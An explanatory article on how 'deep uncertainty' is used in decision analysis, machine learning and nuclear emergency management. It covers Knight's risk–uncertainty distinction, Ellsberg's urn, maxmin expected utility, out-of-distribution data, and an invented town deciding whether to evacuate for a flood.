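# Deep uncertainty in machine learning and AI, and how it differs from the Knightian sense in decision analysis

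## One phrase with several meanings

Deep uncertainty is a term from decision analysis, the study of how to choose among actions with uncertain results. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, a page by the American policy-research institute RAND, applies the term to situations where experts or stakeholders do not know, or cannot agree on, the models that describe a system, the probabilities of its key variables, or the value of its possible outcomes. The Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty (DMDU) Society, a professional association, has nearly the same definition but adds that the parties may also disagree about which consequences to consider.

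When researchers in machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from examples, use "deep uncertainty" or a similar phrase, they often mean something different from what decision analysts mean. The field seems to have no standard definition. Depending on the author, the phrase may refer to the uncertainty that a program attaches to its own prediction, the unreliability of predictions on unfamiliar data, or events that nobody foresaw. In AI policy, it refers to uncertainty about the AI systems themselves. The isolation of these fields from one another probably explains some of the differences. Bammer and Smithson introduced *Uncertainty and Risk*, a collection of essays from twenty disciplines and professions, by complaining that specialists are usually unaware of developments in other fields.

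### What "deep" describes

A neural network is a program that passes its input through successive layers of simple calculations. Engineers call a network deep when it has many layers, and "deep learning" is learning with such networks. In "deep uncertainty", the word "deep" can therefore refer to the network, meaning uncertainty in deep learning, or to the uncertainty itself, meaning that it is severe. One way to tell which meaning is intended is to ask whether the opposite would be a shallow network or uncertainty that ordinary statistics can handle.

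The "deep" in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) refers to the network, since the paper presents a simple method for estimating uncertainty in deep networks. *Depth Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (2020) sounds even more like the decision analysts' phrase but is less related to it. Its method treats the number of layers as a random quantity because the designer does not know how deep the network should be. It assigns probabilities to the possible depths and computes with them, whereas decision analysts would say that under deep uncertainty one cannot do this with any confidence.

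A paper with AI in its title may still use "deep uncertainty" in the decision analysts' sense, as *Generative AI-assisted Participatory Modeling in Socio-Environmental Planning under Deep Uncertainty* (2026) does. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024), a paper on AI risk, also adopts the decision-analytic definition. It uses this definition to argue that some predictions are fundamentally unknowable, but acknowledges that decision analysts consider such predictions unnecessary for a reasonable choice. Researchers who study severe uncertainty also differ in what they emphasise. The risk researcher Roger Kasperson, in a chapter that Bammer and Smithson summarise, focuses on high levels of ignorance, subjective judgment in place of experience, and decisions that rest on ethical grounds as much as on risk assessment.

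### Distributions, lists and data

A probability distribution assigns each outcome on a list, called the state space, a number between 0 and 1, and the numbers add up to 1. A fair die's state space has six outcomes, each with probability 1/6. If the die rolls down a drain, the distribution assigns no probability to that outcome because it isn't on the list.

Prediction programs share this limitation. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2024) describes a network that reads handwritten zip codes. Its state space is the ten digits, and it must divide a total score of 1 among them for every image, even one of a bug splattered across the page. Adding an eleventh entry for "none of the above" is difficult because a network learns each entry from examples, and its developers have no set of examples that represents everything else in the world.

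Those examples are the training data. Deployment data are the inputs the program receives once people use it. A self-driving car trained on the roads of San Francisco has little or no snow in its training data, so its deployment data would be different in a Boston winter. Such data are called out-of-distribution (OOD) because they come from a different source or process than the training data.

*Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), a survey, formally defines new data as out-of-distribution (OOD) when the joint distribution of the input X and the right answer Y differs from the one behind the training data. The inputs may change while the relation between input and answer, P(Y|X), stays the same, which the survey calls covariate shift. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images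 and used at night. The relation itself may also change, which the survey calls semantic shift. For example, if a housing estate has paved over a hillside, the same rain raises the river further than it used to.

These terms are used more loosely than the definitions above suggest. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* uses "semantic shift" only for a change in the label distribution, and *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) describes the meaning of OOD as a continuum of interpretations.

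### An invented flood

A hypothetical town uses five neural networks to predict whether its river will flood tonight. The town's engineers trained all five on the same thirty-year record of storms but started each from different random settings, so the networks learned somewhat different rules. Tonight's storm is coming from the east, and no storm in the record came from there. The networks predict flood probabilities of 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 per cent. The mayor must decide by nine o'clock whether to evacuate the streets beside the river.

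Whether tonight's storm is OOD in the strict sense depends on why the record contains no eastern storms. If they have always come about once a century, the chance of seeing none in thirty years is 0.99^30, or about 74 per cent, and tonight's storm is a rare draw from the same process that produced the training data. If eastern storms are new because the climate has changed, the process is different and the storm is OOD. The engineers cannot tell from one storm which explanation is right. Weather researchers often skip the distinction and call an event OOD when it is rarer and stronger than anything in the training set.

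Hurricane Sandy reached the East Coast of the United States in 2012 after what Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, call a "unique westward turn". They used a weather model to make small changes to the starting conditions of Hurricane Fiona, which tracked north over the Atlantic in 2022, and got a storm with a track like Sandy's. Four other Atlantic hurricanes gave similar results, which suggests that the starting conditions for an unprecedented path may differ only slightly from those for an ordinary one.

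The five networks form an ensemble, a group of models whose predictions the engineers combine. Their average probability of a flood is 4 per cent, with a spread (standard deviation) of about 1.4 percentage points. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, found that ensembles of this type give higher uncertainty estimates on out-of-distribution (OOD) examples. On that reading, the uncertainty in the town's forecast looks fairly low.

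To judge whether the town can trust the report on familiar storms, the engineers can check its calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Of all the nights with a forecast of 4 per cent, about four in a hundred should have brought a flood. They can't make this check for eastern storms because they have no past nights to count. Rudner and Toner note that calibration on familiar data does not guarantee calibration on data that differ meaningfully from it, and that all the members of an ensemble can give the same wrong answer.

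*Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with FourCastNet, a neural network that forecasts global weather. The researchers took weather data for 1979 to 2015 and deleted every sample in which air pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals. Stronger storms have lower pressure, so this removed roughly all tropical cyclones of Category 3 and above. They trained five versions of the network on the remaining data, each from a different random starting point, and tested them on the 20 Category 5 storms of 2018 to 2023.

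Hurricane Lee's pressure dropped below 970 hectopascals in 2023, yet every forecast from these five networks kept it above 980 for the full five days, with no sign that anything was wrong. Networks trained with the same amount of data removed at random, but with the strong storms kept in, did about as well as networks trained on the full record. All the networks performed alike on everyday weather, so testing them only on such weather would not have exposed the weakness.

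It is unclear how far this applies to the town, because Sun and colleagues withheld strong storms from training, whereas the town's data lack storms from one direction. When they withheld strong storms from only one ocean basin, the networks still showed some skill in that basin, which is more encouraging for the town. Evidence on unusual paths is less encouraging. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) reassessed Pangu-Weather, another neural network, on storms from 2020 to 2024. Pangu-Weather beat the physics-based models on cyclone tracks overall but did worse on rare sudden turns, such as Typhoon Khanun's in 2023.

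*Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) compared three newer systems across 178 tropical cyclones. The two operational ones outperformed a leading conventional ensemble by a larger margin near cyclones than globally. The study tested the models as their developers had trained them, with no class of storm deliberately removed from the training data, so it does not overturn the result of Sun and colleagues. The 4 per cent may still be about right or badly wrong.

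Suppose the town's experts disagree about the flood model. One hydrologist thinks rain from the east will fall behind a ridge and drain into the next valley. Another expects it to land on the steep slopes above the town and reach the river within two hours. The record doesn't show which of them is right, and the five networks can't settle it either, because they were trained only on that record. If the hydrologists also disagree about how to weigh a needless evacuation against a flooded street, their dispute falls under the third part of RAND's definition as well.

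"Flood" and "no flood" cover every logical possibility for the river tonight, but that list can still leave out events that matter to the town. The rain might loosen a hillside and dam the river upstream. The gauge would stay low all night, so "no flood" would be correct, but the dam would give way in the morning.

### Knowns and unknowns

People often sort such cases in a grid, by whether someone knows something and whether they are aware of knowing or not knowing it. The American defence secretary Donald Rumsfeld made the grid famous in 2002, although defence contractors had been speaking of "unknown unknowns" since the 1960s. *How can we know unknown unknowns?* (Smithson, 2019) connects the grid with a 1993 paper on ignorance by the philosopher Ann Kerwin. Here is the grid for the invented town.

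| | The town knows it | The town does not know it |
|---|---|---|
| The flood office is aware of this | Known known: the level at the river gauge | Known unknown: how much rain will fall by midnight |
| The flood office is unaware of this | Unknown known: which culvert clogs in heavy rain, recorded in a road crew's log that the office has never opened | Unknown unknown: the landslide, until somebody mentions it |

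Smithson, a psychologist, explains that people cannot name their own current unknown unknowns, because naming one requires being aware of it. Somebody else has to identify it. For example, a visiting geologist can warn the mayor that the hillside could slide. The landslide then becomes a known unknown, which the town can add to its state space.

Smithson also distinguishes things people are wholly unaware of from false convictions, which are things they wrongly believe they know. The landslide is an example of the first. If the engineers believe that thirty years of storms include every kind of storm, they hold a false conviction, which they could in principle discover by applying a stricter standard of proof.

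How people draw up the list also matters. Replying to a reader of the same post, Smithson mentioned preliminary experiments in which people with no prior beliefs built a state space sensibly, much as biologists do when they sample the species in an ecosystem. In those experiments, people with stereotypes about what they would find let these override everything else.

The grid also helps place deep uncertainty as decision analysts use the term. According to the DMDU Society's *Managing deep uncertainty*, people under deep uncertainty can list plausible futures but cannot rank them by likelihood or importance. On that account, much of deep uncertainty consists of known unknowns. The hydrologists' disagreement fits this description, but the landslide does so only after the geologist mentions it.

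Several groups of specialists would advise the mayor differently. Decision analysts would start with the hydrologists. They build on the economist Frank Knight's distinction between risk, where probabilities can be measured, and uncertainty, where they cannot. Emergency managers would ask what can be settled before nine o'clock. Deep-learning researchers would look at the networks' numbers, and they commonly divide uncertainty into aleatoric, which comes from randomness in the data, and epistemic, which comes from lack of knowledge. Some machine-learning researchers would replace the single 4 per cent with a credal set, which is a set of probability distributions, and would not choose one of them. Critics who describe the world as open, meaning that it keeps producing new kinds of situation, would press the mayor about the hillside. Researchers in AI safety and policy would ask how systems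 like these networks behave in untested conditions and what their successors will be able to do.

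## Decision analysis: unmeasurable probabilities and parties who cannot agree

Knight (1921), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, separated risk from uncertainty to explain why businesses make profits. He reasoned that perfect competition would bring the price of a product down to what it costs to make, even if luck affected production, as long as producers knew the odds. For example, champagne producers cannot tell which bottles will burst in the cellar, but the proportion that burst is nearly constant, so they treat the breakage as a cost, like labour, and pass it on to customers. To explain profit, Knight needed a kind of ignorance that producers could not treat as a cost in this way.

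### Three ways to reach a probability

Knight asks where probabilities come from. Some come from calculation, and he calls these a priori. Anyone who knows that a die is perfect can work out that the chance of a six is 1/6, and throwing the die a few hundred thousand times would add nothing. Businesses almost never meet probabilities of this sort.

Statistical probabilities come from counting. An insurer can't work out from first principles what share of a city's buildings will burn next year, so it looks at how many burned in the past. This estimate is less reliable when the buildings counted together face different risks, as a timber warehouse and a stone church do, so insurers keep dividing their groups and adjusting their rates.

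People rely on estimates when there is no valid way to group cases. Knight's example is a manufacturer considering whether to enlarge his factory. He weighs whatever he can measure and forms an opinion. He will probably also form an opinion about how far to trust the first one, and he may express it as a fraction, such as seven chances in ten. Although this fraction looks like a probability, nobody can check it because there are too few similar decisions to count.

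Knight regarded only estimates as true uncertainty because they concern cases that cannot be grouped. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 houses, each with a 1 per cent chance of burning this year, and the fires are independent. The insurer can expect about 100 fires, and the total will usually fall within 20 of that. Its bill is therefore fairly predictable, even though each owner faces a small chance of ruin. Nobody can group the factory extension with similar cases in this way. When Knight separated risk from uncertainty in his next chapter, he therefore put both calculated and counted probabilities under risk. On his account, profit is the income of entrepreneurs who act on estimates.

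Knight treated the difference between risk and uncertainty as a matter of degree. He wrote that there are "all gradations" between a uniform group of fire hazards and a unique act of judgment, and he doubted that anyone ever lacks every basis for comparison. People can always form a group if they accept a loose enough idea of similarity. The invented town has thirty years of records if it counts tonight's weather as a storm, but none if it counts it as an eastern storm. Knight's distinction does not determine which group is right.

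Knight also described grouping judgments by the person who made them instead of by event. The mayor might ask how often the second hydrologist has been right about unusual weather of any kind. Knight thought people constantly rely on such track records but can seldom turn them into proper statistics. Townsend et al. (2024) interpret his "true uncertainty" as uncertainty about what is possible, which would bring it closer to unknown unknowns.

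John Maynard Keynes published *A Treatise on Probability* in the same year as Knight's book and also denied that every probability has a number, but for a different reason. For Keynes, a probability is a logical relation between evidence and a conclusion. Sometimes the evidence determines a number, sometimes only a ranking against other probabilities, and sometimes neither. If the barometer is high but the clouds are black, a person may have no reason to call rain more likely than dry weather, less likely, or equally likely.

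Keynes also distinguished a probability from its weight, which is roughly the amount of relevant evidence the probability is based on. A 4 per cent chance of flooding estimated from hundreds of similar storms has more weight than a 4 per cent chance based on a hunch, although the probability is the same.

### Betting as if one had probabilities

The philosopher Frank Ramsey and the statistician Leonard Savage inferred a person's probabilities from their choices, which leaves little room for Knight's distinction. Suppose a ticket pays $100 if the river floods tonight, and the mayor would pay at most $4 for it. For amounts this small, she is acting as if the chance of a flood were 4 per cent. The method gives her a probability even though no eastern storm is on record.

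Her prices do have to be consistent. If she would pay $60 for a ticket that pays $100 in a flood, and another $60 for a ticket that pays $100 if there is no flood, someone can sell her both. She will have paid $120 for a pair of tickets that is certain to return $100. Theorists call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a Dutch book, and a person whose prices obey the laws of probability cannot fall victim to one.

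Savage built a full theory on this idea in 1954. He set out seven postulates about preferences and proved that anyone who satisfies them behaves as if maximising expected utility. Utility is a number for how much the person values an outcome. The expected utility of an action is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the outcome's probability. Savage also proved that the person's preferences fix a single set of probabilities for this calculation. He offered the postulates as maxims, not as a description of how everyone behaves, and asked readers whether, on reflection, they would want to follow them.

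Decision theorists often call it Bayesian to assign a numerical probability to every conceivable event. The economist Milton Friedman argued that we may treat people as if they did this, and he concluded that Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty was invalid.

Knight had already conceded part of this. He wrote that in a single case, people act the same way whether they face a measurable risk or an unmeasurable uncertainty. Someone who knows only that an urn holds red and black balls has to bet as if the chances were even, although the true proportion may be three to one. Knight was even willing to call risk "objective" probability and uncertainty "subjective" probability.

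So the two sides partly mean different things by measurement. Ramsey and Savage showed how to measure what a person believes, or at least what the person is prepared to bet. Knight wanted to know how often an event happens in a group of similar cases. The mayor's $4 is a measurement of the first kind. It doesn't show how often floods happen, so an insurer who relied on it to sell flood cover could still go bankrupt.

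That reply leaves Savage's theory standing as an account of how a sensible person chooses. Daniel Ellsberg, an analyst at RAND, attacked it there.

### Ellsberg's urn

In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, Ellsberg (1961) looked for situations in which reasonable people would break Savage's postulates and, after thinking it over, stand by their choices. His best-known example is an urn of 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws one ball at random, and each bet pays $100 or nothing.

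| | Red (30 balls) | Black (0 to 60 balls) | Yellow (the rest of the 60) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| Bet 2 | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| Bet 3 | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| Bet 4 | $0 | $100 | $100 |

People first choose between bets 1 and 2, and then between bets 3 and 4. Most prefer bet 1 to bet 2 and bet 4 to bet 3, because bet 1 wins on exactly 30 balls and bet 4 on exactly 60, while bet 2 might win on none and bet 3 on as few as 30.

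No single set of probabilities fits both choices. Suppose the chooser has some probability for each colour and simply prefers a better chance of winning $100. Preferring bet 1 to bet 2 then means

P(red) > P(black).

Preferring bet 4 to bet 3 means

P(black) + P(yellow) > P(red) + P(yellow).

Subtracting P(yellow) from both sides gives P(black) > P(red), which contradicts the first line. The proof doesn't depend on the person's attitude to risk, so a different utility function for money won't remove the contradiction.

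Decision theorists usually call the violated postulate the sure-thing principle. Under this principle, people should ignore any event in which both options pay the same. Bets 1 and 2 both pay nothing on yellow, and bets 3 and 4 both pay $100 on yellow. Without the yellow column, bet 3 is identical to bet 1 and bet 4 is identical to bet 2, so a person who follows the principle and prefers bet 1 must also prefer bet 3.

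The proof assumes that the urn stays the same for both choices. Someone who suspects the experimenter of filling the urn after hearing the bet has good reason to avoid bets 2 and 3, because P(black) then differs between the two choices. But suspicion probably doesn't fully explain these choices, given who made them.

Ellsberg put his examples to some leading decision theorists. Paul Samuelson and Gerard Debreu kept to Savage's postulates. Howard Raiffa was inclined to break them but felt guilty about it, and Jacob Marschak broke them cheerfully. Savage himself, when Ellsberg tested him in February 1958, was among those who broke the postulates and stood by their choices. These responses show that people can stand by such choices after reflection, but the group was too small and unusual to show how common the choices are. Laboratory experiments from the 1960s onwards found that they are common.

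A minority of people instead prefer bets 2 and 3. No probabilities fit their choices either, by the same proof with the signs reversed. Ellsberg considered them no less reasonable than the majority. He was interested in what he called ambiguity, where a person has some information but little confidence that any one assignment of probabilities is better than the others.

### Choosing by the worst probability

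Ellsberg's own explanation was that many people in this condition act as if the worst outcomes were somewhat more likely than their best estimates suggest. Gilboa and Schmeidler gave a simpler rule an axiomatic foundation in 1989. The chooser should take the action *a* that maximises

min over *p* in *P* of Σ *p*(*s*) × *u*(*a*(*s*)), with the sum running over the states *s*.

Here *s* is a state of the world, such as "the ball is black", *a*(*s*) is the result of the action in that state, and *u* gives the utility of that result. A probability distribution *p* assigns each state a probability *p*(*s*), so the sum is the action's expected utility under *p*. The set *P* contains all the distributions that the chooser takes seriously, and "min over *p* in *P*" is the lowest expected utility across these distributions. The chooser picks the action for which this minimum is highest. Economists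 call this rule maxmin expected utility, and it is also called maximin.

For the urn, let λ be the probability of black, which can be anything from 0 to 2/3. Red has probability 1/3 and yellow has 2/3 − λ. We set the utility of $100 at 1 and the utility of nothing at 0.

| | Expected utility | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Bet 2 | λ | 0, when there are no black balls |
| Bet 3 | 1 − λ | 1/3, when there are no yellow balls |
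| Bet 4 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

The rule recommends bets 1 and 4, which are the usual choices. It avoids the contradiction because it uses one distribution to evaluate bet 2 and another to evaluate bet 3.

The size of the set *P* controls how cautious the rule is. If *P* contains only one distribution, the rule is ordinary expected utility. If it contains every possible distribution, the chooser compares actions only by their worst outcomes. Ellsberg's rule lies in between, since it takes a weighted average of the expected utility under the best estimate and the lowest expected utility in the set.

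Gilboa and Schmeidler also identified the conditions a person's preferences must meet for the rule to describe them. Two of these conditions matter most. One is certainty-independence, which requires that a person who prefers one option to another keep that preference when both are mixed in the same proportion with the same sure payoff. Classical theory requires this for mixtures with any option, including other uncertain bets.

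Their other important condition, uncertainty aversion, says that a person who is indifferent between two bets will find a mixture of them at least as good. For example, a $100 bet on black might have no chance of winning, and so might a $100 bet on yellow. But letting a fair coin decide which colour to bet on removes the ambiguity, because the chance of winning is then ½λ + ½(2/3 − λ), which is 1/3 whatever the urn contains.

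Their theorem is the counterpart of Savage's for a set of distributions *P* instead of a single distribution. A person who meets its conditions behaves as if choosing by some utility function and some set of distributions. The theorem does not specify which distributions belong in the set, and this matters a good deal in practice. If the mayor admits every probability of a flood from 0 to 100 per cent, then under the rule she must evacuate whenever a needless evacuation is less bad than a flooded street full of people.

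*Objective and Subjective Rationality* uses the same set of distributions to define two standards. A choice is "objectively rational" if its expected utility is at least as high as the alternative's under every distribution in the set, and "subjectively rational" if it does at least as well by the worst-case rule. Bets 1 and 2 have no ranking by the objective standard, because bet 2 is better if more than 30 balls are black and worse if fewer are. Someone who still has to choose can use the subjective standard.

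### Is it reasonable to avoid ambiguity?

Defenders of Savage accept that people make Ellsberg's choices but deny that they should. Raiffa gave a neat argument against those choices, also in 1961. In his example, a fair coin decides which bet you get. Under option A, heads gives you bet 1 and tails gives you bet 4. Under option B, heads gives you bet 2 and tails gives you bet 3. A person with the usual preferences prefers what A offers whichever way the coin falls, and so seemingly must prefer A.

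But the two options are equally good. If the ball is red, option A wins on heads and loses on tails, and option B does the reverse. Each option also gives a 50 per cent chance of $100 if the ball is black or yellow, so no mixture of balls in the urn could favour one of them.

Ellsberg answered that Raiffa had either changed the problem or assumed a preference that is not compelling in the new version. The maxmin rule makes the first answer more precise. It gives both A and B a value of 1/2, because the coin again cancels out the ambiguity in option B. Without the coin, it still ranks bet 1 above bet 2 and bet 4 above bet 3.

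This is consistent, but the person's preference changes once the coin lands. Suppose the person accepts option B and the coin lands before anyone draws a ball. Whichever side comes up, the person would now pay a little to switch to what A would have given, despite having thought a moment earlier that B was just as good. Savage's followers regard this as a sign that something has gone wrong. Their opponents can reply that the coin offered protection only until it landed.

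If nothing favours black over yellow, a Bayesian can also derive the probabilities by treating the urn as one picked at random from 61 urns, which contain 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 60 black balls. The average number of black balls is 30, so the chance of black is 1/3, the same as red. A person who reasons like this should be indifferent between bets 1 and 2, and between bets 3 and 4. The two sides disagree about whether not knowing the proportion is the same as knowing that someone picked it at random.

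Some economists who work on ambiguity share part of the Bayesians' doubt. Nehring agrees with Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009) that theories of ambiguity fail to show that Ellsberg's choices are rational responses to it. He thinks people should aim for robustness instead of trying to avoid ambiguity, and may reasonably break the usual rules of consistency to achieve it.

There is also evidence that some people avoid ambiguity when they have nothing to gain by it. In a later version of the experiment, people draw two balls from an urn, putting the first back before drawing the second, and win if the colours match. If a fraction *q* of the balls are red and the rest are blue, the chance of a match is *q*² + (1 − *q*)². This is 1/2 when the urn is evenly split and higher otherwise. An urn with an unknown proportion therefore can't be worse than one with 50 red and 50 blue, yet people often choose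 the 50–50 urn. Neither the maxmin rule nor Savage's theory recommends this choice, so part of what Ellsberg observed may simply be dislike of not knowing.

None of this seems to settle the matter against Ellsberg. Savage admitted in his book that his theory could not distinguish probabilities a person feels sure of from those they do not. In private letters he allowed that Ellsberg might have a point, but he knew of no mathematical theory with more realistic assumptions. Gilboa and Schmeidler later supplied one, and others followed, though none has been as widely accepted as Savage's once was. The case for a single probability is probably strongest when a person makes many moderate bets, so that errors may cancel, and weakest when one mistake would be ruinous. When Knight discussed treating a single case as one of many, he made an exception for decisions that stake a person's whole fortune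 or life.

### When the parties disagree

All these theories describe one person making a choice. Public decisions usually involve several people, and decision analysts moved furthest from Knight in dealing with such decisions.

In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) wanted to help governments choose policies whose effects may last for a century. Their definition of deep uncertainty has three parts, models, probabilities and values, as does the one on RAND's page. The part about probabilities covers Knight's question, and the definition adds models, values and the phrase "cannot agree on".

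Uncertainty about models can do more damage than uncertainty about the numbers in them. Before the Channel Tunnel opened in 1994, most forecasts of its passenger numbers left out competition from low-cost airlines and price changes by ferry companies. Better estimates of the variables the forecasters included would not have corrected these omissions. Twenty years after it opened, the tunnel still had not carried the number of passengers they had predicted.

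The words "cannot agree on" mean that a group can be deeply uncertain even if every member holds exact probabilities. Suppose one of the town's hydrologists puts the chance of a flood tonight at 1 per cent and another puts it at 30 per cent. Evacuating causes 1 unit of harm, and a flood with people still in their homes causes 10. The expected harm from staying is 10 times the probability of a flood, so evacuating is better if that probability is above 10 per cent. The first hydrologist would stay and the second would leave. Neither has trouble deciding, and each could satisfy all of Savage's postulates.

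The town has to decide how to combine the two hydrologists' figures. A simple average gives 15.5 per cent, which favours evacuation, but it assumes that the hydrologists deserve equal trust. Under a weighted average, the town should evacuate only if the second hydrologist's figure gets more than about 31 per cent of the weight. The first hydrologist has no reason to accept that weight, and Savage's theorem does not provide a reason, because it derives probabilities from a single person's preferences.

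A Bayesian would probably say that the mayor has to decide, so she should treat the two opinions as evidence and form her own probability. This is reasonable if she has the authority and the residents will accept her judgment. It works less well for problems like climate policy, where many governments have to act and none can impose its probabilities on the rest. It also makes the mayor the one who is uncertain, without showing that either hydrologist was wrong.

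Disagreement about values can produce the same deadlock even when nobody disputes the odds. Suppose everybody in town accepts that the river floods on 4 in every 100 nights like this one. A resident who considers a flood 10 times as bad as an evacuation will want to stay, since 10 × 0.04 is less than 1. A neighbour who considers it 50 times as bad will want to leave, since 50 × 0.04 is 2. Knight would call this risk, but Lempert and colleagues' definition makes it deep uncertainty if the residents cannot agree on how bad a flood would be.

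A drawback of including values in the definition is that it puts moral and political disagreements under the same name as gaps in knowledge. Research on the river cannot settle how the residents should weigh a lost night's sleep against a neighbour's drowning. The definition includes values because an analyst who recommends the best policy has to choose a model, probabilities and values, and anyone who rejects one of these can reject the recommendation. Lempert and colleagues therefore look for strategies that do reasonably well under many combinations of assumptions.

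By 2019, researchers in the field had reworded the definition around a system, such as a river basin or a transport network. Its three parts are now the system's external context, how the system works and where its boundaries lie, and which outcomes matter and how much. The definition no longer names probability distributions, the one item that came straight from Knight, and it adds the system's boundaries. If a flood office treats a hillside as outside its system, its calculations will leave out a landslide there, however much rainfall data it collects.

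Leaving probabilities out is controversial. In climate research, some argue that nobody can derive reliable probabilities for the climate of the distant future, because it depends on how much people will emit. Others reply that if experts don't give probabilities, non-experts will supply worse ones. This repeats the quarrel between Knight and Savage with more at stake. A planner who must decide the height of a sea wall will act as if some outcomes were more likely than others, even if nobody has stated their probabilities.

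The decision-analytic approach is still in use. In *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, Lempert (2025) considers how the approach could reshape policy analysis in a rapidly changing world.

### Levels of uncertainty

Decision analysts also rank uncertainty by depth. Walker, Lempert and Kwakkel use a scale that runs from complete certainty to total ignorance, with five levels in between. A later version has four levels but splits the last in two, so the versions may differ only in how the levels are counted. The table follows the later version.

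| Level | What analysts can say | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Complete certainty | Everything, precisely | None in practice |
| 1 | The past is a good enough guide that nobody needs to measure the uncertainty | Mail delivery |
| 2 | The possible outcomes have probabilities | Which supermarket queue to join |
| 3 | There are a few plausible futures, without probabilities | Keeping an umbrella in the car |
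| 4a | There are many plausible futures, within some bounds | How a city will develop |
| 4b | Analysts know only that they do not know | A shock that nothing in the past pointed to |
| Total ignorance | Nothing | None in practice |

A single decision can involve several levels of uncertainty, because analysts assign a level separately to the forces acting on a system, the way the system responds, the outcomes, and the weights people give those outcomes. The flood office might have good probabilities for tonight's rainfall (Level 2) but two rival accounts of where the water will go (Level 3).

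Only Level 4 counts as deep on this scale, whereas Knight's uncertainty starts at Level 3, where probabilities are no longer available. The two levels are separated because different methods suit them. Planners who face a handful of futures can write a scenario for each and pick a policy that does well in most of them, but they cannot do this when there are thousands of futures, or none that they trust. Walker and colleagues quote the systems analyst Edward Quade, who wrote in 1989 that "stochastic uncertainties are therefore among the least of our worries", meaning uncertainties that have probabilities.

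The scale does not fit the definition perfectly. Two hydrologists with two models give the town a short list of plausible futures, so the scale puts its problem at Level 3, which is not deep. But the hydrologists cannot agree on how the system works, which is enough to make the problem deep under the definition. The scale measures how much the analysts can list and quantify, while the definition also depends on whether the people involved accept one another's lists and numbers.

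## Emergency management: what cannot be settled in the time available

Decision analysis defines deep uncertainty without reference to the time available for a decision. If two hydrologists cannot agree on how a river responds to eastern storms, their town faces deep uncertainty regardless of whether it has an evening or ten years to decide. Emergency managers often have only hours, and some researchers who advise them include the shortage of time in their definition of deep uncertainty.

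Members of CONFIDENCE, a European research project on uncertainty in nuclear accidents, disagreed about what "uncertainty" should mean. Some scientists wanted to reserve the word for cases that suit a probability model, but emergency managers use it much more widely. French, Haywood and colleagues (2020) adopted the managers' broader usage in *Different types of uncertainty in nuclear emergency management*. They list nine types of uncertainty in three groups, and warn that the list is incomplete and that the types overlap.

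| Group | Type | Example in a nuclear emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the external world | Stochastic or aleatory | What the weather will be |
| | Actor | Whether people will take iodine tablets or shelter when told to |
| | Epistemic | Which of several models describes what the reactor is releasing |
| Modelling and analysis errors | Judgemental | Which settings to choose for a model of the plume |
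| | Computational | Errors from approximations in the computer code |
| | Model | The gap between a model of how crops take up radioactivity and real soil |
| Internal uncertainties about ourselves | Ambiguity and lack of clarity | Whether food just under the permitted radiation level counts as "safe" |
| | Value, social and ethical | How much money a lower dose is worth |
| | Depth of modelling | Whether the analysis is good enough to act on |

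Deep uncertainty has no row of its own, and "depth of modelling", despite its name, is about something else. French and colleagues use "deep" for a degree that some uncertainties, particularly epistemic ones, reach. An uncertainty is deep, or "severe", when people know too little to assess it or to "build a probability model of our uncertainty convincingly in the time available". They add that data may be sparse, and that experts may disagree about both what is happening and how to model it.

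RAND's definition of deep uncertainty includes values, but French and colleagues treat a dispute over values, such as how much money a lower dose is worth, as a separate type of uncertainty that people have to resolve by deliberation because modelling it would not help.

### Is it only a matter of time?

*Deep Uncertainty*, an undated one-page note from Experts in Uncertainty that lists Simon French as its contact, describes cases where probabilities could be assigned in principle but not in practice before someone has to act. Different experts may give probabilities anywhere from 0 to 1, or disagree about which events belong on the list, and no study could resolve their differences before the decision. This position falls between Knight and the Bayesians. Some writers who use Knight's language hold that certain probabilities cannot be defined at all, but the note allows that a person with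 enough time could arrive at one, so a follower of Savage could accept this kind of deep uncertainty.

In the 2020 paper and the note, uncertainty is deep when emergency managers lack the time and data to form a convincing probability model, even if research could settle the matter later. Experts need not disagree, since a single expert with no data would also lack such a model.

The idea that later research will settle the question is also an addition. Often no research is needed, because within a day or two everyone knows whether the reactor released anything. Other questions stay open much longer. Scientists still cannot tell which of the people exposed to a low dose of radiation will fall ill, and French and colleagues count this as epistemic uncertainty too.

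An earlier paper, *Uncertainty Handling during Nuclear Accidents* (French, Argyris and colleagues, 2017), leaves time out of its definition of deep uncertainty. It defines an uncertainty as deep when the range of plausible probabilities is so large that a simple quantitative analysis can resolve few issues, and people also have to judge how much the uncertainties matter. It mentions urgency separately, as something that makes deep uncertainty harder to handle. By this definition, an uncertainty with a wide enough range of probabilities would still be deep if the managers had a month.

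Whether a range of estimates is too wide depends on the decision. In the invented town, the five networks' forecasts all fall below 10 per cent, the point at which evacuation becomes the better choice, so the differences between them don't matter. The hydrologists' figures fall on both sides of 10 per cent, so the choice depends on which figure the town uses. The town could learn more by measuring where the water goes in an eastern storm, but the only eastern storm available to measure is tonight's.

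More time doesn't always bring better information. *Decision-making under uncertainty* (Comes, Adrot and Rizza, 2017), a chapter in a European Union handbook on disaster risk, points out that data from many sources may conflict and that people in power may withhold what they know. After Cyclone Nargis in 2008, Burma's military government imposed a media ban that kept relief workers from finding out what survivors needed, and waiting would not have helped much while the ban lasted.

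### Rehearsing a nuclear accident

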